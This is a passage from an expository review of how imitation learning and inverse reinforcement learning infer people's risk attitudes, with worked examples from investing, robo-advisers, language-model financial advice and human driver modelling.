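where $k$ controls how fast the learner updates. Suppose one candidate is risk-neutral and another maximises CVaR at level 0.5. They value the original gamble at 75 and 0 euros. If the expert takes the sure 50, the regret is 25 for the first candidate and zero for the second. With 150 euros as the unit and $k=4$, the value in Cheng and colleagues' main simulations, this one answer roughly halves the weight of the risk-neutral candidate relative to the other.

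One version of the method chooses the next question using the two leading candidates. For each possible question, it calculates the regret under each candidate of choosing the other's preferred option, then picks the question with the largest product of the two regrets. For the original gamble, the product is $25\times50=1{,}250$. A question on which the candidates agree has a product of zero.

In simulations with 36 candidates, Cheng and colleagues found the right one with both random and designed questions. Random questions took up to 5,000 rounds and designed ones far fewer. The agents always gave the answer that was best by their own standards. If the costs are known, a single question can in theory identify any one of $L$ risk measures. But that question needs $L$ options and $2L+1$ outcomes, so for 36 candidates a person would have to compare 36 gambles over 73 outcomes.

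Cheng and colleagues also tried a case where the true CVaR parameter, 0.24, lay midway between two candidates. The learner reached no decision with random questions, but designed questions eventually led it to put its weight on the closest candidate. That is useful if a close match is good enough, but it also means the learner can become confident in a wrong candidate.

### When the answers are often wrong

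People sometimes choose wrongly because they are tired, misread the question or like two options almost equally. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for such errors. They also consider distortion riskmetrics, a broader class than the distortion risk measures in DistIRL. Both classes weight the quantiles of the outcome, but in a distortion riskmetric the distortion function $h$, which sets the weights, may make some of them negative. The broader class therefore includes measures of spread, such as the gap between a high quantile and a low one.

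Liu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the losses and the odds and has a finite list of candidates for $h$. After each answer, the learner multiplies a candidate's weight by 0.55 if the candidate would have given the same answer and by 0.45 if not. These small updates limit the damage from a mistaken answer but also slow learning. If the true candidate and a rival would answer every question differently, the learner needs about 29 questions on average to favour the true candidate by 100 to 1 when the person answers in line with her true preference 90 per cent of the time, and about 115 when she does so 60 per cent of the time. A learner who knew that the figure was 90 per cent could make larger updates and need only about three questions, but such large updates would be risky with a less reliable person.

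The simulation results are broadly consistent with this arithmetic. Liu and colleagues used 19 candidates and based the questions on historical data for 100 large American stocks. When the simulated agents followed their true preference 60 per cent of the time, the method provisionally identified it after about 100 questions. At 90 per cent, it converged faster and fluctuated less.

They also prove that the error eventually shrinks exponentially. But with the settings from these simulations and 60 per cent reliability, their bound on the error gives no information at 95 per cent confidence until the learner has asked almost four trillion questions. Only the simulations suggest that 100 questions may be enough.

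The method can also choose a wrong candidate when the right one is missing. It classified an agent who cared about the worst 5 per cent of losses as one who cared about the worst 10 per cent. This error can halve the tail loss attributed to the agent. For a gamble that loses 100 euros one time in 20 and otherwise nothing, the average tail loss is 100 euros at 5 per cent but 50 euros at 10 per cent.

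The convergence proof requires the person to be right more than half the time on every question. Someone who is occasionally tired may still meet this requirement, but someone who consistently misunderstands probability does not. Suppose a risk-neutral person treats every stated chance of 50 per cent as if it were 30. She values an even chance of 150 euros at 45, the same as someone whose distortion function gives that chance a weight of 0.3. The reversed bet does not distinguish the two either, because she treats its 50 per cent chance as 30 too. We therefore cannot tell from her choices whether she is cautious or mistaken. To find out, someone would have to explain the odds to her and see whether she changes her mind.

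## What goes wrong when investors and traders are imitated?

Trading records list what an investor bought and sold, but they may leave out how much money she had, cover only calm markets, or mix her trades with those of other clients. An imitator trained on such records can hold the right number of shares on average and still take risks she would refuse.

### An investor with a floor

An investor who never wants her wealth to fall below 80 might subtract 80 from her wealth, put three times the remainder into shares and keep the rest of her money in cash that earns no interest. With 100 she would hold 60 in shares, and with 90 she would hold 30. Fund managers call this rule constant proportion portfolio insurance.

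A clone learns from recordings of the investor, whose wealth is 100 half the time and 90 the other half, but the recordings don't show her wealth. If training minimises the squared error in the amount held, the clone's best prediction is the average amount held, 45. The market then falls by 25 per cent.

| Wealth before | Investor's shares | Investor's wealth after | Clone's shares | Clone's wealth after |
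|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 85 | 45 | 88.75 |
| 90 | 30 | 82.5 | 45 | 78.75 |

The investor and the clone both average 83.75 after the fall. Their average wealth would match after any market movement, because both hold 45 on average. But the clone holds too much when wealth is close to the floor and too little when it is further above. From a wealth of 90, the clone ends below the floor after any fall of more than about 22 per cent, while the investor's own rule keeps her from ending below it after a single fall of up to a third, whatever her wealth.

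A second fall makes the difference larger. With 82.5 left, the investor cuts her shares to 7.5, so another 25 per cent fall leaves her with about 80.6. The clone still holds 45 and drops to 67.5.

Changing the training objective to maximum likelihood does not help. The clone learns that she holds 60 half the time and 30 half the time, so when it has 90, it sometimes holds 60 and ends at 75. Recording her shares as a percentage of wealth doesn't help either. The percentages are 60 and 33, and a clone that holds their average puts 42 into shares when it has 90. After the fall it has 79.5, which is still below the floor. A clone given her wealth as an input can learn her actual rule, provided the recordings cover enough levels of wealth.

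### When the market changes

Some investors' choices do not depend on wealth in this way. Merton's rule, named after the economist Robert Merton, gives the best fraction of wealth to hold in shares as

$$w=\frac{\mu-r}{\gamma\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu-r$ is the expected return on shares above that on cash, $\sigma$ is the volatility of shares (the standard deviation of their yearly return) and $\gamma$ is the investor's risk aversion. The rule assumes a power utility function, continuous trading and constant market conditions. With a premium of 6 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, an investor with risk aversion 2 holds 75 per cent in shares and one with risk aversion 6 holds 25 per cent.

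Because wealth does not appear in the formula, a clone that copies the percentage copies the investor's policy exactly, and so reproduces her whole distribution of returns, as long as market conditions stay the same. A clone that copied the *amount* would fail, because its target holding would stay at 75 even if the first investor's wealth fell from 100 to 50.

The floor investor follows a version of the same rule. If her utility is the square root of her wealth above 80, her risk aversion towards that surplus is 0.5, and under Merton's formula she holds three times the surplus in this market. Because of the floor, the percentage she invests depends on her wealth.

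Now let volatility rise to 30 per cent while the premium stays at 6. The two investors cut their holdings to about 33 and 11 per cent. A clone trained only in calm markets has no recordings of this response and keeps holding 75 or 25 per cent. An investor's certainty equivalent, as a yearly return above cash, is

$$w(\mu-r)-\tfrac12\gamma w^2\sigma^2.$$

For the first investor this is 1 per cent if she adjusts and about −0.56 per cent if she leaves her money with the clone, which is worse than holding no shares. The same is true of the second investor, because holding more than twice the Merton share is always worse than holding cash.

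An imitator that knew Merton's rule could adapt to the new volatility without knowing $\gamma$, by multiplying the old percentage by $0.2^2/0.3^2$, or four ninths. Adapting to a change in beliefs is harder. An investor with risk aversion 2 who expects a premium of only 2 per cent holds 25 per cent in the calm market, as does the investor with risk aversion 6. If both come to believe that the premium is 6 per cent, the first moves to 75 per cent and the second stays at 25. An imitator could not predict this difference from their earlier holdings, which were identical. This is an example of the general difficulty of separating preferences from beliefs.

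### One clone for many clients

A firm with few recordings of each client might train one model on all of them. If half of its clients have risk aversion 2 and half have 6, and the model can't tell them apart, it holds 50 per cent in shares for everyone in the calm market. That would suit an investor with risk aversion 3, which none of the firm's clients has.

The error costs the bolder clients the equivalent of 0.25 percentage points a year. The cautious clients lose 0.75 points, which is everything they gain from owning shares. If three quarters of the recordings come from bold clients, the clone holds 62.5 per cent in shares, and the cautious clients would be better off keeping their money in cash.

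Pooling can also create reactions that no client has. If the firm recruited its boldest clients during a boom, the recordings from rising markets contain more shares. The clone may then learn to buy more when prices rise, even though every client kept a constant percentage in shares.

Some designers pool experts on purpose. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) combines several trading strategies into one "pseudo-expert". It uses a Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of distributions, and gives more weight to strategies that performed better. With equal weights and the usual squared distance, the barycentre of a strategy that always holds 75 per cent and one that always holds 25 per cent is a strategy that always holds 50 per cent. If performance means return, a long boom would shift the average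 towards the bolder strategy.

Orra and colleagues then train the imitator further on market rewards and constrain its actions to keep drawdown, the fall from an earlier peak, within set limits. They report that it performs better and has more stable risk than classical trading rules and recent reinforcement learning methods. A trading firm may want this, but the final policy's caution comes from the drawdown limits as well as from the experts.

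### Language models as financial advisers

The obvious remedy for pooling is to give the model a description of the client. Language models can take this description in words, and several studies have examined how they use it.

In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three older models an investor questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab, 100 times each. They first asked each model to answer as an individual investor, then as a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking one. Higher scores mean greater risk tolerance.

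| Average risk score | No attitude given | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.7 | 11.4 | 21.7 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.0 | 9.7 | 17.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 19.7 | 9.0 | 21.8 | 38.5 |

Without instructions, a client's result would therefore depend partly on which model she used. The instruction had a much larger effect than the choice of model. Age, wealth and experience also affected the scores. GPT-4o averaged 13.2 for an investor of below-average wealth and 29.6 for one of above-average wealth. These scores come from a questionnaire, and a model that gives cautious answers may not recommend a cautious portfolio.

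*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with people who had answered a survey of risky choices. Both models were more cautious than the people, as measured by the risk aversion of a power utility function, the same kind of quantity as Merton's $\gamma$. OpenAI's o1-mini came closer to the human answers. Predictions in Chinese were further from the real responses than predictions in English, so the language of the prompt may also affect a model's apparent risk attitude.

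*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) examines actual portfolio recommendations from language models. Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently, and asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted simple statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' characteristics. For most of the language models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 per cent of the predictive weight, and income accounted for very little. For the largest GPT-5.4 model, the weight was spread more widely across the characteristics.

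Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse and argue that it falls short of the legal standard for suitable advice, which requires an adviser to consider the client's full circumstances. The economic case is less clear. In Merton's basic rule, risk aversion is the only characteristic of the client that matters, so relying heavily on it need not be a mistake. In richer models, wages, debts and the date when the client needs her money also matter, and a floor like the one at 80 often comes from such needs. Two clients who describe themselves as "moderate" may have very different floors.

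They also measured how similar the portfolios were across clients, on a scale where 1 means identical. Without web search, the averages ranged from 0.26 for GPT-4o to 0.38 for GPT-5.4 Mini. The two Merton investors in the calm market, who hold 75 and 25 per cent in shares and the rest in cash, score 0.33, so real differences between clients can occur at these levels of similarity. Web search raised the similarity by 0.04 to 0.09 for the GPT-5.4 models, apparently because it led them to the same current products.

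Relying on a client's statement also assumes that the statement is accurate. Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues review evidence against this in *Robo-advising* (2019). In one experiment, six standard questionnaires gave poorly correlated assessments of the same investor. Another study found that people tolerate more risk in hypothetical situations than in real ones. An adviser that follows the stated attitude perfectly would then put many clients into portfolios too risky for them.

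### Copying a trading program

The clearest recent measurements of a trading clone come from *AllocFlow* (2026), in which Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a model to imitate a programmed strategy that trades cryptocurrency futures every hour, going long on some coins and short on others. They tested the model on data from November 2024 to December 2025, with trading fees deducted. The Sharpe ratio in the table is average return divided by the volatility of returns.

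| | Expert program | Clone | Clone after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly return | 33.9% | 27.8% | 51.4% |
| Largest drawdown | 19.6% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.47 | 0.95 | 2.19 |

The clone earned about 18 per cent less than the expert, but its largest drawdown was almost 50 per cent deeper.

Imperfect copying is a better explanation than hidden wealth, which is an unlikely cause because the expert program chooses its positions from market data and works with a fixed account size. The expert smooths its signals over 24 hours, whereas the clone generates a new portfolio each hour from random noise and market data, and Wang and colleagues note that their training does not force the clone to be equally smooth. Chance may also have contributed, since the largest drawdown in a 14-month test can come from a single bad episode.

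The design would have trouble with the floor investor, however, because all positions are relative to a fixed account size and the model's input includes neither its profits so far nor its current holdings. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues added current holdings to the input of the model already trained with reinforcement learning. Average daily trading fell from about 2.0 to 1.4 times the account size and the largest drawdown from 12.8 to 11.9 per cent, though the second figure comes from a single training run. Holdings are not the same as wealth, so even this version would have no measure of its distance from a floor.

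Wang and colleagues used imitation only as a starting point. They then rewarded the model for portfolios with a high Sharpe ratio over the following 24 hours and mildly penalised it for departing from the clone. After this training, the model sometimes did the opposite of the expert. It switched to betting against one coin before the coin fell by 22 per cent in a day, while the expert and the clone stayed long through much of the decline.

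The final balance between risk and return depends on that reward. Rewarding total return instead raised the yearly return to 60.6 per cent and the largest drawdown to 16.8 per cent. The expert's attitude to risk had little influence on which of these policies resulted.

### Estimating an investor's risk aversion

An adviser that knew a client's risk aversion could recalculate her portfolio when the market changed. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate risk aversion, but none of the studies below tests its estimates against choices that real clients made with their own money. The nearest evidence is a 2019 study by D'Acunto and colleagues, which Alsabah and colleagues cite. It found that real investors diversified more and showed weaker behavioural biases after adopting a robo-adviser, an automated investment service. The study measured how the advice affected trading, not whether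 a program can learn a client's attitude to risk from her choices.

#### Asking clients to choose portfolios

The robo-adviser that Alsabah and colleagues propose can either invest on a client's behalf or ask her to pick the portfolio herself. Asking costs her time, so it should stop once it knows enough. The client maximises expected return minus $\theta$ times variance, which means that each choice implies a value of $\theta$:

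$$\theta=\frac{\mu-r}{2w\sigma^2}.$$

In their medium-volatility market, shares earn 0.675 percentage points a month more than cash and have a monthly volatility of 4 per cent. A client who puts half her money into shares has an implied $\theta$ of about 4.2. Her $\gamma$ in Merton's rule is twice as large. She makes mistakes, but the model assumes that she is right on average, so the robo-adviser averages the values of $\theta$ implied by several choices.

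They simulated the investors and based the market conditions on American business-cycle data and forecasts by the fund company Vanguard. Within two years, a robo-adviser that asked five questions in each of three market states performed nearly as well as one that knew every client's preferences. Its estimates were rough, so a good portfolio evidently does not require the exact value of $\theta$. In the main simulations a client's mistakes could shift $\theta$ by up to 3 in either direction, so an average of five answers typically misses the true value by about 0.8. Their general bound would require roughly 25,000 answers to identify the exact value with 95 per cent confidence on their grid, which has steps of 0.1.

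The robo-adviser learns a separate $\theta$ for each market state. Alsabah and colleagues did this because real investors seem to take more risk after strong markets, as clients of the robo-adviser Betterment do. But answers from calm markets then don't help estimate $\theta$ in turbulent ones, so the client has to answer questions again when volatility rises. If a client panics in every crash, the method records the panic as her risk aversion in that state, whereas a human adviser might try to talk her out of it.

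#### Reading the attitude from fund holdings

Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, avoid questions altogether. They assume that an observed portfolio $x$ is nearly the best solution of

$$\min_x\ \tfrac12\,x^\top Qx-\rho\,c^\top x,$$

where $Q$ contains the variances and covariances of the assets, $c$ their expected returns and $\rho$ the investor's risk tolerance. With one risky asset, $\rho$ plays the part of $1/\gamma$ in Merton's rule. Their algorithm takes one portfolio at a time and moves its estimate of $\rho$ towards a value that would reproduce the holdings, with smaller moves as more data arrive.

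They first applied it to nine portfolios run by a trading program, with yearly return targets of 10, 20 or 30 per cent. Higher targets generally led to higher estimates of risk tolerance, although several estimates swung sharply in the market turmoil of March 2020. Portfolios with more assets also tended to have lower estimates, which the researchers attribute mainly to a numerical effect.

Yu and colleagues then estimated the risk tolerance of seven American mutual funds over 24 quarters, using holdings filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The ranking mostly agreed with the funds' betas, a standard measure of exposure to market movements. This confirms that the method can identify a risky portfolio, but it is weaker evidence about anyone's attitude to risk, because two of the funds track the S&P 500 and hold shares because they are in the index. The paper explains that public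 fund data are easier to discuss than clients' private data, but a fund's holdings reflect its mandate, and its investors may keep most of their wealth elsewhere.

The method also needs the returns the investor expects, but it uses past averages instead. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (Cha, Pham and colleagues, 2025) also includes trading costs and a dislike of companies with poor environmental or social records in the objective. The investor subtracts both from the expected return before choosing. In the Merton example, a person with risk aversion 2 who dislikes shares as much as losing 4 percentage points of return holds 25 per cent in shares, the same as someone with risk aversion 6 and no such dislike.

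Cha and colleagues prove that one can separate risk aversion from costs using holdings if market conditions vary enough and the scale of the parameters is fixed. In tests on simulated investors, they recovered trading costs accurately but ethical preferences only partly. They also illustrated the method on real exchange-traded funds, again without clients whose preferences were known.

#### Asking clients to score a recommendation

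The newest proposal, *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026), requires less from the client. The robo-adviser makes one recommendation at a time, and the client scores how well it suits her. In their model, the score is the probability that she would accept the recommendation, and it falls steadily as the adviser's guess moves away from her true risk aversion. If the score is exact and she also says whether the portfolio is too cautious or too bold, the adviser can therefore identify her risk aversion at once.

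Real scores would be noisy, so the adviser averages the risk-aversion values implied by successive answers. Wang and Wong simulated clients whose feedback contained random shocks in 40 per cent of interactions. In one example, the ninth recommendation scored 95 per cent with averaging and 91 per cent when the adviser used only the latest answer. In another, the scores were 99.7 and 67 per cent. They did not test the method on real clients, whose star ratings may not follow the formula that links scores to risk aversion.

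The learned attitude carries over to new markets. Their main results use exponential utility, and each period the share price is multiplied by $u$ with probability $p$ or by $d$ otherwise. The best amount to invest is

$$s=\frac{1}{\gamma(u-d)}\ln\frac{p\,(u-1)}{(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

With $\gamma=5$, $u=1.15$, $d=0.9$ and $p=0.7$, the adviser invests about 1.00. If $p$ falls to 0.6, the adviser cuts the investment to 0.65 without asking anything, while a clone trained in the old market would still invest about 1.00. The adviser's new choice is right only if it estimates the new odds correctly.

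The adviser also has to assume the right shape for her utility. Under exponential utility, the amount held in shares does not depend on wealth. An adviser that assumed this, and learned the floor investor's attitude when she had 100 and held 60 in shares, would recommend 60 again when she has 90. A 25 per cent fall would leave her with 75, less than the simple clone's 78.75. If the adviser asked her again at 90, it would infer that her risk aversion had doubled, although she is following the same rule as before.

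## What goes wrong when human drivers are imitated?

A model trained to imitate a human driver can fail in two ways. Small steering and braking errors can build up until the car leaves the road, and the model can also fail to reproduce the driver's caution or boldness. These failures look alike from outside. Both can cause crashes, but crashes are so rare that an ordinary test may reveal neither problem.

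### Crashes too rare to show in a test

Suppose a human driver crashes on one trip in 100,000 and a model trained to imitate her crashes on one in 10,000, but their speed, spacing and progress are otherwise the same. A trip has a return of 100 if it ends safely and −10,000 if it ends in a crash.

| | Human | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Average of the worst 1 in 10,000 trips | −910 | −10,000 |
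| Chance of no crash in 1,000 test trips | 99% | 90% |

A developer who tests the clone on 1,000 trips will probably see no crashes. She would need about 30,000 trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

A perfect match of occupancy measures would prevent this failure. A crash rate is an average (how often the car reaches a state of collision), so two drivers with the same occupancy measure crash equally often. But recordings of ordinary traffic contain few or no crashes, so they provide almost no information about that part of the occupancy measure. Even a perfect match could miss the link between a driver's risks and her circumstances, for instance if she takes chances only when she is late.

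### GAIL on the highway

In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) trained driver models on recordings of highway traffic. In each test, they replaced one recorded car with a learned policy and replayed the others. They simulated 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times each, so they compared 56 hours of simulated driving with less than three hours of human driving.

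BC predicted the human's path best for about two seconds, but then its errors accumulated. The GAIL policies had the lowest collision and off-road rates of all the learned models. A GAIL policy with memory came closest to human rates of lane changes, collisions and off-road driving. But it braked hard less often than people do because it rarely took extreme actions. This inaccuracy is worrying because a hard stop is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

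The simplest baseline shows why typical behaviour is a poor way to judge a driver. It ignored the road and drew its acceleration and turn rate from one fixed distribution. Its speeds, accelerations and turn rates were distributed much like those of human drivers, but it drove straight ahead, never braked hard and often collided.

Collision rates also need careful interpretation because the replayed cars could not fully respond to the policy's car. A rule-based driver that should never collide had roughly the same collision rate as the best GAIL policy, so the simulator caused some of the recorded collisions. Kuefler and colleagues also counted hard braking, partly for this reason.

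A policy that drives one car acceptably may fail when it drives many. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) found that such a policy quickly lost accuracy as it took over more cars in a scene, because each car's small errors disturbed its neighbours. Training one shared policy on many cars at once made the decline more gradual.

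### Telling errors from attitude

The timing of a failure helps identify its cause. If a clone starts from a moment in a human recording and immediately leaves a different gap than the driver did, it has learned the wrong choice for that driver. If it starts well and drifts off course several seconds later, compounding error is the more likely cause. Leaving the road is nearly always an error, since bold drivers want to stay on it as much as timid ones do.

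An experiment that Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe separates the two problems unusually well. The experts were rule-based drivers on a simulated oval track, in four styles:

| Style | Speed and acceleration | Distance to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | high | small |
| Passive | low | large |
| Speeder | high | large |
| Tailgating | low | small |

Ordinary GAIL drove competently, but it kept to an individual driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards an average of all four drivers. A second model, trained without a simulator, inferred the style from a short stretch of the driver's earlier behaviour and held an appropriate speed, but its steering errors accumulated until it ran off the road. A version of GAIL that also inferred the style from earlier driving had the lowest error over the longest period.

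Such a style label still only summarises behaviour. An imitator could learn from it that a driver follows other cars closely, but not whether she would do so on ice.

### Coherent risk measures

Some researchers tried to infer a driver's attitude to risk so they could predict how she would respond to new dangers. The main early attempt is *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017). Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) published an extended version, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*.

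Both papers assume that a driver judges an uncertain cost $Z$ by a coherent risk measure $\rho$. Such a measure has four properties:

- If one cost is never higher than another, it counts as no riskier.
- Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by exactly that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so diversifying never hurts.

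A theorem from mathematical finance says that every measure with these properties has the form

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_q[Z],$$

where $\mathcal P$ is a set of probability distributions. In other words, the driver considers every distribution in her set and prepares for the one with the highest expected cost. If the set contains only the true distribution, she is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, she always prepares for the worst. CVaR at level $\alpha$ corresponds to a set in which each outcome may be up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it really is.

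Suppose a driver chooses a gap of $u$ metres behind another car. The cost is $u^2$ if the car ahead keeps going, because she wants to stay close, and $(10-u)^2$ if it brakes. The true chance of braking is 10 per cent, so a risk-neutral driver leaves a gap of one metre. A driver who prepares for the worst case among all chances from 10 to 30 per cent leaves three metres, because braking is the worse outcome at small gaps and the worst case is therefore a 30 per cent chance of it. A driver who minimises CVaR at level one third also leaves three metres.

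An observer who knows the cost function can work backwards from the three-metre gap:

1. Find the probability of braking that would make this gap the best choice. It is 30 per cent, with an expected cost of $0.7\times9+0.3\times49=21$.
2. Remove every probability that gives this gap a higher expected cost, which means everything above 30 per cent. If her set had contained a higher probability, she would have left more room.

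The observer still does not know the lower end of her set, but that end does not affect her choice here. With more than two possible outcomes, the set is a many-sided shape, and each observed choice removes part of it in the same way. In an artificial example with three outcomes, Singh and colleagues came close to the true set after about 20 choices. They also prove that with unlimited choices from all relevant situations, the remaining set predicts every action correctly if the costs are strictly convex in the driver's action and some technical conditions hold.

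### Preparing and reacting

Driving requires a sequence of choices, so the papers divide it into two alternating phases. At regular intervals, the car ahead begins a new, randomly chosen manoeuvre. The driver behind has to prepare beforehand without knowing which manoeuvre is coming, and afterwards she only has to react.

This division makes it possible to separate her costs from her risk attitude. While she reacts, nothing about the current manoeuvre is uncertain, so Majumdar and colleagues use ordinary IRL on those periods to estimate how much she minds being too close or too far away. They then calculate how she would have reacted to the manoeuvres that did not happen. Given those costs, they can infer from her preparation which outcomes she was guarding against.

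The extended version lets the driver look two manoeuvres ahead. Exact slicing then becomes impractical because the observer would have to reconstruct too many plans that the driver never carried out. Singh and colleagues instead fix the directions of the cuts in advance, then choose their positions and the cost weights to make the recorded driving as probable as possible. They also limit the driver to a short list of manoeuvres taken from recordings of her own driving. With these changes, the method is no longer guaranteed to converge.

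The driver in this model considers only future costs, so the model does not fit an investor trying to keep her wealth above a minimum or a driver who takes more risks the later she is running.

### The driving game

In the first game, ten participants used a joystick to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds the lead car began one of five manoeuvres. It kept its normal speed 65 per cent of the time and slowed sharply only 2.5 per cent of the time. Participants saw a countdown to each new manoeuvre but did not know the probabilities.

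The most cautious participants dropped back just before each change and closed up again afterwards, while the boldest stayed close throughout. This helps with the problem of rare events. A minute of training data has a 47 per cent chance of containing no sharp slowdown, but it still shows the driver's caution, so an observer can learn how a driver prepares for an accident without seeing one.

Majumdar and colleagues trained on one minute of driving per person and tested on another. The table gives the average error in predicting the distance behind the leader over two-second periods.

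| Participant | Risk-neutral model | Risk-sensitive model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 6.7 | −26% |
| 2 | 9.7 | 8.5 | −12% |
| 3 | 7.4 | 6.3 | −15% |
| 4 | 5.8 | 5.2 | −10% |
| 5 | 6.1 | 5.8 | −5% |
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | −4% |
| 7 | 4.1 | 4.0 | −2% |
| 8 | 3.4 | 3.9 | +15% |
| 9 | 5.6 | 11.6 | +107% |
| 10 | 5.7 | 3.9 | −32% |

The risk-sensitive model had a lower error than the other model for eight of the ten participants. For participant 9, its error was about twice as large as the other model's, because the observed choices had ruled out almost nothing and its predictions allowed for nearly every possibility. That one failure almost cancels the gains, leaving average errors over all ten participants of 5.9 for the risk-sensitive model and 6.0 for the other.

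The second game was more realistic, with a commercial driving simulator, a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader carried on, sped up or slowed down (with a probability of 30 per cent each) or changed lanes (10 per cent). This time the risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader better for all ten participants, by 2.6 to 22 per cent and about 11 per cent on average.

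The risk-sensitive model improved most on the risk-neutral one for a participant who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. In the inferred set of probabilities, the leader's chance of slowing down ranged from 50 to 85 per cent. When the cars came within four lengths of each other, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that she would brake, while the risk-neutral model predicted that she would get even closer. Most of the risk-sensitive model's mistakes happened when the cars were far apart and little was at stake. For a participant who followed at about three lengths, the two models did equally well.

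These gains do not show that the participants were risk-averse, because the risk-neutral model used the true probabilities, which nobody had told the participants. A risk-neutral participant who wrongly believed that the leader slowed down 60 per cent of the time would also hang back, and the risk-sensitive model would also predict her behaviour better than the risk-neutral one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their model combines attitude to known risks with attitude to unknown ones. In one of their cases, the inferred set gave the leader little chance of slowing down and a wide range of chances of speeding up, yet the participant often braked in advance. This is hard to read as caution of either kind, because braking makes little sense for someone worried that the car ahead will pull away.

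The predictions tested in both games were also short and started from the participant's real position. This keeps most compounding error out of the comparison, which helps in studying risk attitude, but the results don't show how often an imitator would crash if it drove by itself for an hour.

### Predicting other drivers

An automated car needs to predict other people's risk-taking even if it doesn't imitate them. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, consider a car about to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver whose light has just turned yellow. If the car wrongly predicts that she will stop, the two may collide.

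Many robots use a "noisily rational" model of people, in which the probability of an action rises with its expected reward. With two actions, this model never gives the worse one more than a 50 per cent chance. Kwon and colleagues replaced it with cumulative prospect theory, which distorts both rewards and probabilities. For losses, a probability $p$ gets the weight

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\delta}}{\big(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\big)^{1/\delta}},$$

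and a similar formula applies to gains. With a parameter of 0.69 in both formulas, and after rescaling the weights to add up to one, a 5 per cent chance counts as about 12 per cent. A driver facing a 5 per cent chance of a $500 fine then acts as if the expected fine were $58 instead of $25. If stopping costs her $40, she stops, although driving on is cheaper on average.

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. The light turned red either 95 or 5 per cent of the time. They report that between 55 and 80 per cent stopped, depending on the version of the question, even though stopping was the worse choice on average when red lights were rare. The two models fitted equally well when red was likely, but only the prospect-theory model could predict that a majority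 would stop when it was unlikely.

The result is weaker than its statistics suggest. The significance tests seem to compare 30 samples of each model's parameters instead of different people, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would predict new drivers. The prospect-theory model also has more parameters. Imagining a fine also differs from approaching a junction at speed. Kwon and colleagues tested boldness only with simulated drivers, although an automated car most needs to anticipate bold drivers.

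An experiment with a different task tested whether better predictions improve a robot's behaviour. A person and a robot arm stacked cups into either a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 points that collapsed 80 per cent of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, only one more than the stable one, and people chose the stable one in 75 per cent of laboratory trials. When the robot predicted people's choices with the prospect-theory model, it got in the way less and the ten participants finished faster.

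### Drivers who change during a trip

A driver's willingness to take risks may depend on what has happened so far. Some traffic simulators let waiting drivers accept smaller gaps as they become impatient. Suppose a driver turning across traffic wants a six-second gap at first but accepts five seconds after waiting for a minute. If a clone's inputs don't include waiting time, it learns to accept some five-second gaps regardless of how long it has waited. It then sometimes takes the risk of a five-second gap when it has just arrived, and sometimes passes one up after a long wait.

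The two driving games and the yellow-light survey did not vary how long people had waited, so they don't show how common such changes in risk attitude are. Majumdar and colleagues warn that if a driver switched from cautious to risk-neutral halfway through the recording, their slicing method would treat her as cautious throughout.

Memory can help, but only if it covers the right period and training uses it well. Ten-second scenes, for example, are too short to show how a minute's wait affects a driver. In the highway experiments by Kuefler and colleagues, memory improved GAIL but made little difference to BC. Giving a policy its own previous action made the policy worse, because it relied too much on that action and too little on the rest of the scene.

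### Safety rules from the designer

Developers often deal with rare events by adding a safety rule to imitation. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) adds penalties to GAIL in a method called reward-augmented imitation learning (RAIL). Risk-averse imitation learning has the same abbreviation, but the reward-augmented method has no CVaR term. The penalty is $R$ for a collision or leaving the road, and $R/2$ for braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. In a smoother version, the penalty grows as the car nears the edge of the road or brakes harder.

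On highway recordings, the penalties reduced collisions, off-road driving and hard braking. They also brought lane changes and the time between cars closer to human behaviour, although no penalty applied to either. This is probably because a policy that avoids penalized behaviour during training spends more time in situations that resemble the recordings.

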